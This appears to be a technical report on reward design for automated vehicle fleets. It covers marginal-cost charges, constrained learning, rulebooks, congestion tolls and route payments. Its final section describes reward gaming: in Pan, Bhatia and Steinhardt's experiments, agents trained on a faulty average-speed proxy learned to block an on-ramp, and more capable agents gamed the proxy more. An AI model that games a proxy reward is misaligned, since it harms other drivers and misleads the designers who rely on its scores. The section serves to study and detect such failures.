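Other networks need much less weight. Wolpert and Tumer describe two highways between two towns. Each has one stretch that costs 10x per traveller, where x is the number of travellers using it, and another that costs 50 + x. When six travellers split evenly between the highways, each trip costs 83. A link road with a cost of 10 + x is then added between the two 10x stretches. Selfish travellers spread evenly over the three possible routes, and each trip costs 92. This is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's trip worse.

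Charging travellers for the marginal cost they impose on others prevents this. The first traveller to use the link would lower her own cost from 83 to 81 but raise the cost she imposes on others from 22 to 50, so any weight β above about 0.07 keeps her off it. In the two-road network, the same weight achieves only a quarter of the possible saving.

### The Ingolstadt experiment

The Ingolstadt simulation, published by Psarou and colleagues in October 2026, tested this charge with 40% of vehicles automated, each learning independently. The table shows the change in travel time from the period when all drivers were human. The figures are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. All charged vehicles used β = 0.1.

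| Automated vehicles charged | Reruns for the charge | Human drivers | Automated vehicles | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.66% (0.19) | −3.74% (0.75) | −0.50% (0.41) |
| All | 4,140,000 | +1.06% (0.17) | −3.79% (0.71) | −0.88% (0.39) |
| Most influential 40% | 1,660,000 | +1.25% (0.17) | −3.78% (0.73) | −0.76% (0.38) |
| Most influential 10% | 420,000 | +1.50% (0.19) | −3.78% (0.74) | −0.61% (0.40) |
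| Random 10% | 420,000 | +1.60% (0.18) | −3.75% (0.72) | −0.54% (0.39) |

The benefit to human drivers is the best-supported result. Charging every automated vehicle reduced the harm to them by 0.6 percentage points, about three times the spread between runs. The improvement for everyone together was 0.38 points, about as large as the spread, so three runs are only weak evidence for it.

Psarou and colleagues also report, on weak evidence, that the automated vehicles themselves benefit from acting socially. The vehicles' gain rose from 3.74% to 3.79%, a difference of 0.05 points, which is tiny compared with a spread of about 0.7. It is safer to conclude that, at this weight, the charge did not measurably reduce the fleet's gain. That would still be useful to a city negotiating with an operator.

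Raising β to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 points, but it reduced the automated vehicles' gain by 1.3 points and the whole system's gain by 0.5 points. Total travel time was then no better than under selfish routing. In Provins, the system became worse off when β reached 1.

The two-road example doesn't explain why the best weight in Ingolstadt was so low. Because the simulated human drivers there kept to fixed habits, any change of route that improved an automated vehicle's reward at β = 1 would have reduced total travel time by the same amount, so the best arrangement for the city would also have been stable. More likely, the vehicles failed to find it. The charge adds up changes in 1,034 other trips. If removing a vehicle shifted each trip by a random second or so, through slightly different gaps at junctions, the sum would vary by about 32 seconds. At high weights, this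 noise could hide the difference between the vehicle's routes. The vehicles might also have settled into a stable but worse arrangement.

If so, β in such a system depends partly on the learning algorithm and not only on society's price for a minute of delay. A designer who derives a weight of 0.6 from official values of time, but has to lower it to 0.1 to make training work, should record both numbers and the reason for the change, because a better algorithm may later make the original weight usable.

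### The cost of the reruns

Each charged vehicle requires one extra simulation per day of training. Ingolstadt's 414 automated vehicles would therefore require about 4.14 million extra simulations over 10,000 days.

To save some of this work, Psarou and colleagues charged only the vehicles whose choice of route mattered most. They simulated 800,000 days with varied combinations of routes and, for each vehicle, compared the average total travel time on the days it took each of its four routes. They then ranked the vehicles by how much these averages differed. Charging the top 40% kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers. It took 40% fewer extra simulations than charging every vehicle, about 2.46 million including the 800,000 used for the ranking.

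The experiment gives little evidence that ranking vehicles by influence is worth the computation. Charging the most influential 10% left human drivers only 0.1 points better off than charging a random 10%, and the spread between runs was almost twice that. Random selection also avoids the 800,000 ranking simulations. With the computation used for the 40% scheme, the researchers could have charged a random 59% of the vehicles, but they tested random selection only at 10%. The ranking is easier to justify if designers can reuse it, for example to compare several values of β.

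Charging only some automated vehicles can also leave those vehicles worse off. When only the most influential 10% were charged, their trips were 0.18% longer than those of the human drivers they had replaced, while the uncharged automated vehicles' trips were 4.21% shorter. When a random 10% were charged instead, their trips were still 3.45% shorter. Either the charge falls harder on influential vehicles, or their trips had less room for improvement. Either way, passengers in the charged vehicles would have good reason to want different software.

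A formula can replace the reruns when delay on a street depends only on the traffic there. The delay that one more vehicle causes to others is the number of vehicles on the street multiplied by the extra time each of them takes. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, this is 0.6T⁰x⁴, four times the vehicle's own delay. On the four-minute street in the earlier example, a vehicle adds a total of 2.4 minutes to other vehicles' travel time at capacity, and about 12 minutes when traffic is 50% above capacity. The calculation takes almost no computing time, but it doesn't account for queues that spread from one street to another.

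Another option is to train a neural network to estimate each agent's contribution, but Moghaddasi's results show why such estimates should be checked. Units that learned from such a network had a burn score of 27.0%, no better than with the shared reward. Four of the networks predicted the team's results very well but overstated the effect of individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42. Although these results are for fires rather than traffic, a fleet designer can run the same check by comparing the network's estimates with a sample of real reruns.

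### The 2025 experiments

In 2025, Psarou and colleagues tried the charge on a much simpler problem. Twenty-two drivers chose between a short route with a yield sign and a slightly longer one with priority. The network was built so that taking the short route was best for each driver and for the group. The human drivers learned this within 200 days. Ten of them then switched to automated vehicles, which had to learn to take the short route all over again.

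With selfish rewards, the automated vehicles kept disturbing each other's learning and often failed to settle on the short route. With one of the three algorithms tested, the automated vehicles averaged 64 seconds per trip and the remaining human drivers averaged 70. When the reward included the delay to all drivers, the averages fell to 59 seconds for the automated vehicles and 52 for the human drivers. This change also shortened trips for both groups with the other two algorithms.

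Here the charge helped the vehicles learn routes that were already in their own interest. The researchers checked all 1,024 combinations of routes and found that the selfish system had one stable outcome, which stayed the same as β rose to 100. They present this as an advantage of the method, but their argument assumes that the better route for a vehicle is also better for everyone else. In the two-road network, where these interests conflict, the charge is useful because it changes the stable outcome.

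The weights in the two studies aren't comparable either. Most of the 2025 experiments used β = 200, but they first passed each driver's delay through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1. With delays measured in seconds, a driver held up for three seconds then counts almost as much as one held up for ten minutes. This protects learning from extreme values, but it makes the charge closer to a count of the people affected than a measure of their lost time.

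The 2025 paper also includes a short test on the road network of Saint-Arnoult, with 111 drivers, 10 of them in automated vehicles, and β = 0.3. Six of the automated vehicles had shorter trips than under selfish routing, and four had longer ones. Total travel time fell by five seconds out of about 27,494, well within the variation between runs, so the test is too small to show a social benefit. The 10 automated vehicles together saved seven seconds, nearly all on one vehicle's trip, so the other 101 drivers lost about two seconds between them.

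### Earlier mixtures of selfish and social rewards

Researchers had combined selfish and social aims long before these experiments. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) gives each agent an altruism level from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). It points out that altruists can affect whether traffic settles into a stable pattern.

Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, used a mixture borrowed from psychology to train cars that make room for others at highway ramps:

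R = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × reward of other vehicles

The angle φ runs from 0° for a selfish car to 90° for one that ignores its own interests, and tan φ is equivalent to β. Equal concern corresponds to 45°, and the β of 0.1 from Ingolstadt would be about 6°. Valiente and colleagues state that neither extreme is best. A selfish car won't slow down to let another merge, and a car at 90° has no reason to get anywhere unless that helps someone else.

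Their social term is the reward of other vehicles rather than the car's effect on that reward. At a ramp, where a few cars interact for several seconds, the car's effect is large enough to notice. Across a city, the same term would have the noise that makes total delay so hard to learn from.

### Human drivers who respond

All the routing results above come from simulations. The simulated human drivers in Ingolstadt and Saint-Arnoult have fixed habits, and another invented network shows that this could matter a great deal.

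Suppose 500 fleet vehicles and 500 human drivers can all use a middle road that takes n/50 minutes when n vehicles are on it. The humans can also use a northern road that always takes 10 minutes, and the fleet can also use a southern road that always takes 19. At first, the whole fleet takes the middle road and the humans take the northern one. Every trip takes 10 minutes, so the total travel time is 10,000 minutes.

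Now the operator sets β = 1. On the middle road, each fleet vehicle has a 10-minute trip and delays others by 10 minutes, for a total of 20, so some vehicles move to the southern road. In a simulation where the humans never change their habits, 25 vehicles move, the middle road's travel time drops to 9.5 minutes, and total travel time falls slightly, by 12.5 minutes.

Real drivers would notice the faster road. When 25 of them move to it, its travel time returns to 10 minutes, and the charge pushes out more fleet vehicles. This continues until humans have replaced the entire fleet on the middle road. Their trips still take 10 minutes and the fleet's take 19, nine more than before, so nobody has gained and the total has risen to 14,500.

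If every vehicle counts the delay it causes, total travel time is as low as possible on any network. But *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows that if only some vehicles do this and the rest respond selfishly, the total can be up to 1.5 times what it would be if all were selfish, assuming that delay rises linearly with traffic. The worst case occurs when the two groups are equal in size. If delay rises with the fourth power of traffic, as in the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the total can be up to three times as high as if all were selfish.

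These are worst cases. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proved that adding altruistic vehicles never increases total travel time if every route is open to both groups and no part of the network behaves like the network in Braess's paradox. The three-road network fails the first condition because each group has a road that the other can't use. A company could create the same situation in a real city by keeping its vehicles off certain streets. The proof also covers only traffic between one origin and one destination, whereas the Ingolstadt simulation has 306 such pairs.

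The charge may need further adjustment if automated vehicles take up a different amount of road than human-driven ones, for instance by following more closely. *The Role of Differentiation in Tolling of Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2021) shows that charging each vehicle its marginal cost doesn't always lead to the best outcome when traffic mixes the two.

The simulations also kept demand fixed, with the same vehicles leaving at the same times every day, so they didn't test conditions such as a rainy Monday or a closed bridge. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) shows that charges calculated for the wrong level of demand can make total travel time worse than no charge. Rerunning the simulation avoids this during training because it recalculates the charge for each day's traffic. But a policy trained at only one level of demand may keep making the same choices on days when they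 no longer suit the traffic.

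## Limits, priority rankings and outside charges as alternatives to a weighted penalty

A weight sets how much each unit of harm reduces the reward, and the amount of harm then depends on traffic, demand and the learning algorithm. A city may care more about the amount. If it wants exhaust outside a school to stay below a certain level, the designer can set that level as a limit, and training will search for a weight that keeps the fleet within it. Designers can also rank harms in a strict order, train several policies for people to choose from, or rely on a government that charges for the harm directly.

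### Limits and the prices they imply

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary decision process with at least one extra cost and a limit on each. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard form. With one cost, the agent looks for the policy that solves this problem:

Maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here c is the harm done in a step and d is the limit. Most learning algorithms can only maximise a single total, so designers usually combine the two parts in a formula called the Lagrangian:

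L(π, λ) = E[ Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ c(sₜ, aₜ)) ] + λd

The multiplier λ is never negative. While it stays fixed, the agent simply trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, so λ works like any other weight. But the training program keeps adjusting it:

New λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier changes. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes the same rule, in which the multiplier rises when the policy breaks the limit and falls otherwise.

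Suppose the van's choice between the street and the ring road depends only on the operator's time and the delay to others. The street costs the operator $6.00 and delays others by eight vehicle-minutes, while the ring road costs $7.50 and delays them by two. The city allows an average of five vehicle-minutes of delay per trip, and η is 0.02. In each round, the agent learns to take the cheaper route at the current multiplier, and the program then updates the multiplier.

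| Round | Multiplier, per vehicle-minute | Route | Delay | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.00 | Street | 8 | +$0.06 |
| 2 | $0.06 | Street | 8 | +$0.06 |
| 3 | $0.12 | Street | 8 | +$0.06 |
| 4 | $0.18 | Street | 8 | +$0.06 |
| 5 | $0.24 | Street | 8 | +$0.06 |
| 6 | $0.30 | Ring road | 2 | −$0.06 |
| 7 | $0.24 | Street | 8 | +$0.06 |

After that, the van alternates between the routes, and the average delay settles at five vehicle-minutes per trip. The ring road costs the operator $1.50 more but spares others six vehicle-minutes, so the routes cost the same when each vehicle-minute is priced at 25 cents. The multiplier moves back and forth around this price, which economists call the shadow price of the limit. If the city allowed one more vehicle-minute of delay per trip, the operator would save 25 cents per trip.

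A designer who sets a limit still has to judge what the harm is worth, because the limit implies a price. The designer can read that price from the multiplier and compare it with official monetary values. Here the implied price is 25 cents for a minute of delay, below the 30 cents the designer had used, so the limit is looser than a price of 30 cents would justify.

The survey tests the method on a simulated factory that can use dirty energy, which emits 3.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per unit produced, or clean energy, which emits 0.5. Clean energy adds 3 to the cost of a unit, so each tonne avoided costs 3/2.5, or 1.20. This is also the exact shadow price when the limit is 30% of what the factory would emit without one. A fixed weight would work badly here because the best policy uses only dirty energy at a weight of 1.1 and only clean energy at 1.3. A limit is the better choice when a small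 error in the price would cause a large change in the harm.

The learned multiplier settled at 1.40. Average emissions over ten training runs were 28.4, under the limit of 31.35. Profit was 178.4, compared with 186.4 for the exact solution. But the standard error of the emissions was 3.6, so individual runs typically differed from the average by about 11. Some of the ten policies probably broke the limit, so a designer should check the policy that will be used.

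Discounting weakens a limit just as it weakens a penalty. With the factory's daily discount factor of 0.95, a tonne emitted on day 100 counts as about six kilograms, so an inspector who measured tonnes per year could find a violation that the training program missed. For slow harms such as road wear, designers should set the limit on an undiscounted total or a long-run average.

The multiplier can also cause problems during training. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) warns that large swings in it can make learning unstable, and the survey describes a controller that dampens them. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps rising until the penalty outweighs every other term. Because the multiplier usually starts too low, the agent breaks the limit while it learns. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but they are a reason not to train this way on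 real streets.

### Severe harm within an average limit

The van met its limit of five vehicle-minutes by causing eight on half of its trips. Such mixing is common in constrained problems. In another of the survey's examples, there is a limit on how often an operator may replace engines. The best fixed rule within that limit is never to replace one, which earns 3.45, whereas replacing a worn engine with a probability of 41% earns 4.67.

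Mixing matters more when the harm falls on people. Suppose a city limits average exhaust to 10 units per street across 100 streets. A fleet can comply by putting 5 units on each of 99 streets and 505 on the last one. If that street is the fastest route across town, this may well be the most profitable way to comply.

The designer can set a separate limit for each street and each day, and each limit then has its own multiplier. Suppose the multiplier for delay is $1 a minute on one street and 10 cents on another. The fleet could save 90 cents, with no change in total delay, if it were allowed one more minute on the first street and one less on the second. Separate limits are wasteful if the city only wants less delay overall, but if it wants to protect the people on each street, the 90 cents is the cost of doing so.

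Separate limits become hard to manage when there are thousands of streets and days. A designer can instead limit the average over the worst 5% of days, a measure known as conditional value at risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) contrasts this measure with a percentile limit, which ignores how bad outcomes are beyond that percentile. If a street has 95 days with 10 minutes of delay and five days with 2,000 minutes, the 95th percentile is 10 minutes, while the average of the worst five days is 2,000.

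Learning to avoid rare bad outcomes is difficult because the agent sees few of them. In an inventory experiment in the survey, an agent that chose its orders based on the worst 5% of predicted outcomes improved its average result in the actual worst 5% from −57.5 to −55.3, while the best possible policy scored −51.5.

### Strict priorities and their rigidity

Limits still allow trade-offs below the limit, and some harms arguably shouldn't be traded for convenience at all. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy proposed rulebooks for such cases in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the speed limit, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to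 human bodies.

The rulebook then orders the rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher rule less. So no number of saved minutes can make up for a worse violation of a higher rule. Two rules may have equal rank, or no ranking relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that a weighted sum corresponds to giving every rule equal rank.

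The drawback of a strict priority ranking is its rigidity. Suppose a delivery fleet ranks exhaust outside a school above travel time. One route takes 12 minutes and puts 10.0 grams of exhaust near the school, while another takes 50 minutes and puts 9.9 grams there. Under the ranking, the fleet must take the 50-minute route. Because two measurements are almost never exactly equal, the lower-ranked goal hardly ever affects the choice. A fleet that ranked expected harm from collisions first would never leave the depot, since every trip carries some risk.

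Wongpiromsarn solves this by giving each rule a threshold:

Violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

With a threshold of 12 grams, both routes comply, so the fleet takes the quicker one. Each rule can also have its own measure of risk, such as the average for delay and the worst case for collisions. But thresholds bring back some of the arbitrariness that rankings were meant to avoid. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise an earlier learning agent, which had four ranked goals with a threshold for each, because someone has to tune the thresholds by hand. They recommend rulebooks partly because the original version had no thresholds. A threshold is easier to defend when it comes from a public standard, such as one for air quality.

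A ranking can also favour the company that writes it. In one of nuTonomy's simulations, two vehicles suddenly appear ahead and the car can't stop in time. When the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gives it more distance to brake. When the rulebook treats collisions that are the car's fault as worse than those caused by others, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way, which avoids blame but makes the impact faster.

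Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. They leave many of the other priorities to manufacturers. Their software used about 15 rules, but they estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. If a regulator leaves two rules unranked, developers fill in the missing priorities, because the car still has to choose a path.

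One ranking may not suit every situation either. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, allows different priorities in different scenarios, such as when an emergency vehicle is nearby. It starts from a default order and swaps groups of rules until the ranking agrees better with people's judgments of recorded trajectories. Its groups cover matters such as safety, progress and passenger comfort, so a city would have to add rules for exhaust and road wear.

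Strict priorities work well for harms that people agree should come first and for which they can state an acceptable level. They work poorly for delay, carbon and travel time, because most people would accept a little more of one in exchange for a lot less of another.

### Several policies for people to choose from

Where people disagree about the exchange rates, designers can use multi-objective reinforcement learning, which produces a set of policies with different trade-offs. Suppose it gives a city these three, with averages per trip:

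| Policy | Travel time | Delay to others | Exhaust near homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 minutes | 8 vehicle-minutes | 40 grams |
| B | 15 minutes | 2 vehicle-minutes | 15 grams |
| C | 16 minutes | 5 vehicle-minutes | 20 grams |

Policy C is worse than B on every count, so the city can discard it without deciding what any of these harms is worth. Choosing between A and B requires judging whether three extra minutes per trip are worth six vehicle-minutes less delay and 25 grams less exhaust. The policies that remain after such elimination form the Pareto set.

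A simple way to find them is to train one policy for each of many sets of weights. The survey describes how researchers used JUSTICE, a climate model with 57 regions, to train policies for 100 combinations of weights on temperature and economic output, then kept the policies that no other policy beat on both.

This method can miss reasonable compromises. A fourth policy, D, might have a travel time of 14 minutes, 5.5 vehicle-minutes of delay and 30 grams of exhaust. Neither A nor B beats D on all three measures, but the midpoint between them does (13.5 minutes, 5 vehicle-minutes and 27.5 grams). At least one of A and B therefore scores better than D under any weights, so the method never selects D. The fleet could match the midpoint by using A and B on alternate days, but residents might prefer D's steady 30 grams to 40 one day and 15 the next.

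*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a real case in which researchers left the decision to people. They simulated hundreds of ways to allocate donated livers in the United States and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance, and how ill the recipients were for each. They ruled out the options that others beat on every count and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

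### Goods that share no common scale

Searching longer for the right weights won't help if no right weights exist. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Wang describes a test for this. Suppose a resident has no preference between a policy that keeps a street market busy and one that halves the exhaust outside a school. If the two were equally good to her, a small improvement to either, such as one more customer at the market, would make her prefer the improved policy. If she still has no preference after such an improvement, the two policies weren't equally good to her.

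A weighted sum can't represent her view because it gives every policy a number. One of her two policies must score higher or they must tie, and any improvement to either one would break the tie. The Pareto set doesn't identify hard choices either. It would include both of her policies, but it would also include a policy that saved one second per trip and caused a death, which is easy to reject.

Wang suggests using several reward functions, each with weights that a reasonable person could defend. If they all rank the same option first, the agent takes it. If their rankings differ, the choice is hard. In the full comparison of the van's two routes, the ring road was better whenever a minute of delay cost more than about 21.6 cents. If the defensible prices run from 25 to 40 cents, every reward function ranks the ring road first, but if they run from 15 to 30 cents, the rankings differ and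 the designer should ask the city.

Some philosophers reply that hard choices only reflect missing information, although Wang calls this a minority position. A more practical objection is that a fleet has to act, and whatever it does implies some exchange rate. That is true, but it doesn't show that anyone endorses the rate. Wang accepts that a car can't stop to consult people at every hard choice. Routing policies suit consultation better because people can settle the difficult cases before the fleet goes into service.

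Setting different prices for the same good is a separate problem from trading off different goods. If a fleet pays $1 to avoid a minute of delay in one place but refuses to pay 10 cents to avoid one elsewhere, it is probably wasting money, unless the city wants extra protection for the first place. But there may be no correct exchange rate between a street market and grams of exhaust.

### New York's congestion charge

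When a government already charges for a harm, the designer can include the charge in the operator's costs. New York has charged for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan since January 2025. The standard toll for a car is $9, and the charge raised $500 million in its first year for the city's trains and buses (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*). Taxis and app-based services pay by the trip instead, at rates that started at 75 cents for a taxi ride and $1.50 for an app-based one.

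An agent that maximises a robotaxi operator's profit would respond to such a fee without any extra reward term, but it would learn little about congestion from it. A ride that spends three minutes at the edge of the zone costs the same $1.50 as one that crawls through Midtown for half an hour. At 30 cents per vehicle-minute of delay, the fee covers five minutes, however much delay the ride causes others. The agent might learn to avoid the zone, but it would have no new reason to prefer an empty street inside it. Empty cars looking for passengers would pay nothing, because the fee applies to rides. A charge equal to each vehicle's marginal cost would correct these problems, but it would be much harder to collect and explain.

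The toll's large advantage over an internal penalty is that human drivers pay it too. When only a fleet holds back, other drivers can take the space it leaves, as they did in the three-road example. Official counts for the toll's first year showed roughly a tenth fewer vehicles entering the zone.

In an August 2026 entry on Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing* page, the transport analyst Charles Komanoff presents a city health department report as an answer to concerns about regional air quality, and argues that the congestion charge was never about air quality. If he is right, a fleet that pays the toll still needs a separate term for exhaust in its reward function.

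The charge has survived repeated legal challenges. In July 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a case brought by two suburban counties, which had argued that the tolls were discriminatory and restricted the right to travel (Law360, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*). The federal government has also tried to end the programme. New York's transport agencies responded that it can't abandon a cooperative agreement without justification (Law360, *NY Urges 2nd Circ. To Stop DOT Push To End Congestion Pricing*). The federal government was still pursuing its appeal in early November (Colon, 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*). On November 24, Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026) reported that a federal judge had rejected the administration's efforts.

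A designer who relies on a toll therefore has to plan for it to be removed. If only the fee keeps the fleet out of the zone, the cars could return if a court strikes it down. The policy also needs to observe the current fee and be trained on a range of fees. Otherwise, when the fee changes, it will keep behaving as if the old one applied.

### Paying drivers to change routes

Finland prohibits road pricing, so Pardo-González and colleagues trained agents that pay drivers instead of charging them. The simulated network covers the Kamppi district of Helsinki and has 235 road segments and 1,100 origin-destination pairs, with one learning agent for each pair.

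Each agent can subsidise one of several short routes or none. The payment, in units of time, equals how much longer the subsidised route takes than the driver's fastest route, plus a small bonus. If the fastest route takes 10 minutes and the subsidised one takes 13, the payment is slightly more than three minutes. Payments come from a common budget. If the budget can't cover a payment, the driver takes the fastest route. A traffic simulator runs all the trips, and each agent updates its estimate of how well its choice worked. The agents choose at random at first and rely more and more on what they have learned.

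With no limit on the budget, cutting total travel time by 16% required payments worth about 11% of the original total. The 16% already accounts for the longer trips of drivers who changed routes, so the payments would be worth making if the city valued time as highly as the drivers do and could raise the money cheaply.

Smaller budgets gave worse results. With a budget of 50,000 units of time and equal weight on travel time and emissions, emissions still fell, but total travel time was slightly higher than without payments. The researchers suggest giving travel time more weight when the budget is small. They also plotted the trade-offs between time and emissions for each budget, so a city could choose among policies. The paper's abstract states that minimising travel time increases emissions, which is inconsistent with its results, where emissions are below the original level at every budget.

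The simulation assumes that every driver accepts the payment and takes the subsidised route, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. It also keeps the number of trips fixed. In a real city, payments would make driving more attractive and could bring more cars onto the road, whereas a toll discourages trips. Drivers might also pretend to prefer a congested route to be paid for avoiding it. The drivers need no social term in their own decisions, but the city still has to choose the weights on time and emissions. Payments are most useful where tolls are illegal or politically impossible.

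### Who sets the price and how to avoid charging twice

These methods give the decision to different people, and they differ in how easily those people can change it later.

| Method | What people decide | Who usually decides | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | Price of the harm | Operator's designers | Retraining |
| Limit | Amount of harm | Designers, or a regulator with a standard | Retraining, which finds a new price |
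| Priority ranking | Order of harms and thresholds | Designers, or a regulator for safety | Replanning, or retraining if the agent learned the ranking |
| Set of policies | Which trade-off to accept | City or operator | Switching to another trained policy |
| Toll or fee | Price of the harm | Legislature or public agency | A legal process, then a policy that observes the new fee |
| Route payments | Budget and goals | Road authority | Retraining the payment system |

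A toll is slow to change, but people can see it and challenge it in court, as the two counties did. A company can correct its own penalty weight within days. It can also vary the weight by street, while few public charges vary that way.

Many fleets will face both a public charge and an internal penalty, and the designer must avoid counting the same harm twice. Suppose that on a longer trip the street costs the operator $6.00 and the ring road $8.50. Adding delay to others at 30 cents a vehicle-minute brings the full costs to $8.40 and $9.10, so the street is better. Now the city adds a $1 congestion toll on the street. If the designer keeps the whole internal penalty, the street appears to cost $9.40, and the van takes the ring road even though its full cost is 70 cents higher. The designer should reduce the street's delay penalty from $2.40 to $1.40, because the toll covers the rest. The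 penalty for exhaust should stay the same unless the toll covers exhaust too.

A limit makes this adjustment during training. In the first example, where the van was limited to an average of five vehicle-minutes of delay, a $1 toll on the street would lower the multiplier from 25 cents to about 8 cents. The van would still divide its trips equally between the two routes, so the delay to other drivers would not change. The toll would reduce delay only if it exceeded $1.50, because the ring road would then be cheaper for the operator on every trip.

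## Testing for gaming and for side effects left out

Whether the designer uses a weight, a limit or a toll, training may find a way to improve the measured quantities without helping anyone. A policy can also do what the designer intended and still cause a harm that nobody thought to measure. Six tests look for these problems:

| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Score known good and bad behaviours before training | A bad behaviour scores higher than a good one |
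| Train again with one reward term removed | Nothing changes, or the wrong harm increases |
| Train with a range of weights | A harm grows as its penalty rises, or behaviour changes abruptly near the chosen weight |
| Track harms that are not in the reward function | The score improves while one of these harms grows |
| Change the simulator | The benefit disappears, or a new harm appears |
| Release in stages with a comparison group | Harm grows more where the fleet operates than where it doesn't |

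The first test takes minutes of computing and the last takes months, so it makes sense to run them in this order.

### Scoring known behaviours before training

The designer writes short scripts for about a dozen behaviours, such as driving normally, staying parked, circling the block and stopping across a junction. The simulator runs each script, and the reward function scores the result. If stopping across a junction scores higher than driving normally, training an agent is pointless until someone fixes the reward function.

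This test can catch simple errors. In *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale*, Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024) trained cars to approach traffic lights smoothly. Their printed reward function adds a car's speed, 35 points if the car is stopped, and three times its carbon dioxide emissions. Under that formula, a stopped car scores at least 35, while a car moving at 15 metres per second scores 15 plus three times its emissions, so higher emissions raise the score. The trained cars glided through intersections without stopping, so the researchers almost certainly subtracted the last two terms in their code. Anyone who copied the printed formula could find the error by calculating the reward for one stopped car.

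Errors that arise from interactions among many vehicles are harder to foresee. Suppose a reward function uses average speed as a proxy for short travel times. There are 40 cars on a highway and 10 on a ramp, and all of them move at 10 metres per second when the ramp cars merge. If a few automated cars block the ramp, the 40 highway cars speed up to 20 metres per second and the 10 ramp cars stand still. Average speed rises from 10 to 16 metres per second. But if the trip is three kilometres long and the ramp stays blocked for half an hour, average travel time rises from 300 seconds to at least 480.

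A script that blocks the ramp would expose this fault immediately, but only if someone thought to write it, and the agent may learn the behaviour in training before anyone does.

### Experiments with misspecified rewards

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied such failures by training agents on a faulty proxy reward while recording the true reward, which the agents never received. In one environment, the agent controlled a fleet of automated cars among human drivers on a highway with an on-ramp. The true reward covered commute time, acceleration and the gaps between cars. One proxy replaced commute time with average speed and kept the other two terms. Agents trained on this proxy learned to block the ramp.

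Their proxies were faulty in three ways. Some had the right terms but the wrong weights. Others, like average speed, measured a different quantity from the one people care about. The rest measured the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. A fleet's reward function would have this last fault if it counted congestion only in the city centre.

The researchers also varied the agents' capability by changing model size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once its capability passed a threshold, and the true reward dropped sharply.

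The ramp example suggests how this can happen. Suppose blocking the ramp half the time makes everyone brake and lowers average speed to 8. An agent that can't hold its cars in position will do better by letting others merge, and its commute times will look fine. A slightly better agent that can hold the block scores 16 instead of 10, so it has an incentive to switch, and the designer sees no gradual decline beforehand.

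Designers therefore can't certify a reward function by testing it with a weak agent. They should repeat the tests with a larger model, longer training and finer control than they plan to use, and save copies of the policy throughout training. If the score keeps rising while commute times get worse, the agent has probably started gaming the proxy. Designers have to rerun the tests whenever the operator upgrades the agent, even if the reward function hasn't changed.

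### Removing terms and changing weights

To find out what a reward term does, designers can train one agent with it and another without it. In the earlier choice between the street and the ring road, removing the penalty for pollution, carbon or road wear didn't change the route, because the delay to other drivers determined it. Those penalties could still matter in other cases, so each one needs a test in which it should determine the choice, such as two equally quick routes, only one of which passes a school.

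If removing the pollution penalty still changes nothing in that case, the term isn't working. The designer may have confused grams with kilograms, or the agent may be unable to observe where the school is. If exhaust exposure rises when the road wear penalty is removed, the wear penalty has been keeping trucks away from homes by accident, and a later correction to the wear model could send them back. The designer has to train each version several times, because chance alone makes two agents differ. With five terms and three runs of each version, that means training 18 agents.

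A stricter check is to change the weights. When one agent maximises one total, raising the penalty for a harm cannot make the best policy cause more of it. Suppose policy A is best when a gram of exhaust costs 2 cents, and policy B is best when it costs 5. If B emitted more than A, its other benefits would have to outweigh the extra exhaust at 5 cents a gram but not at 2, which is impossible. So if raising the penalty increases measured exhaust by more than the variation between runs, either training has failed or the reward term measures something other than the exhaust in the test.

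This rule doesn't apply when many vehicles each have their own reward, because each vehicle changes the conditions for the others. In Ingolstadt, doubling the weight on other people's delay increased the city's total travel time. Designers of such fleets have to measure the whole system at each weight.

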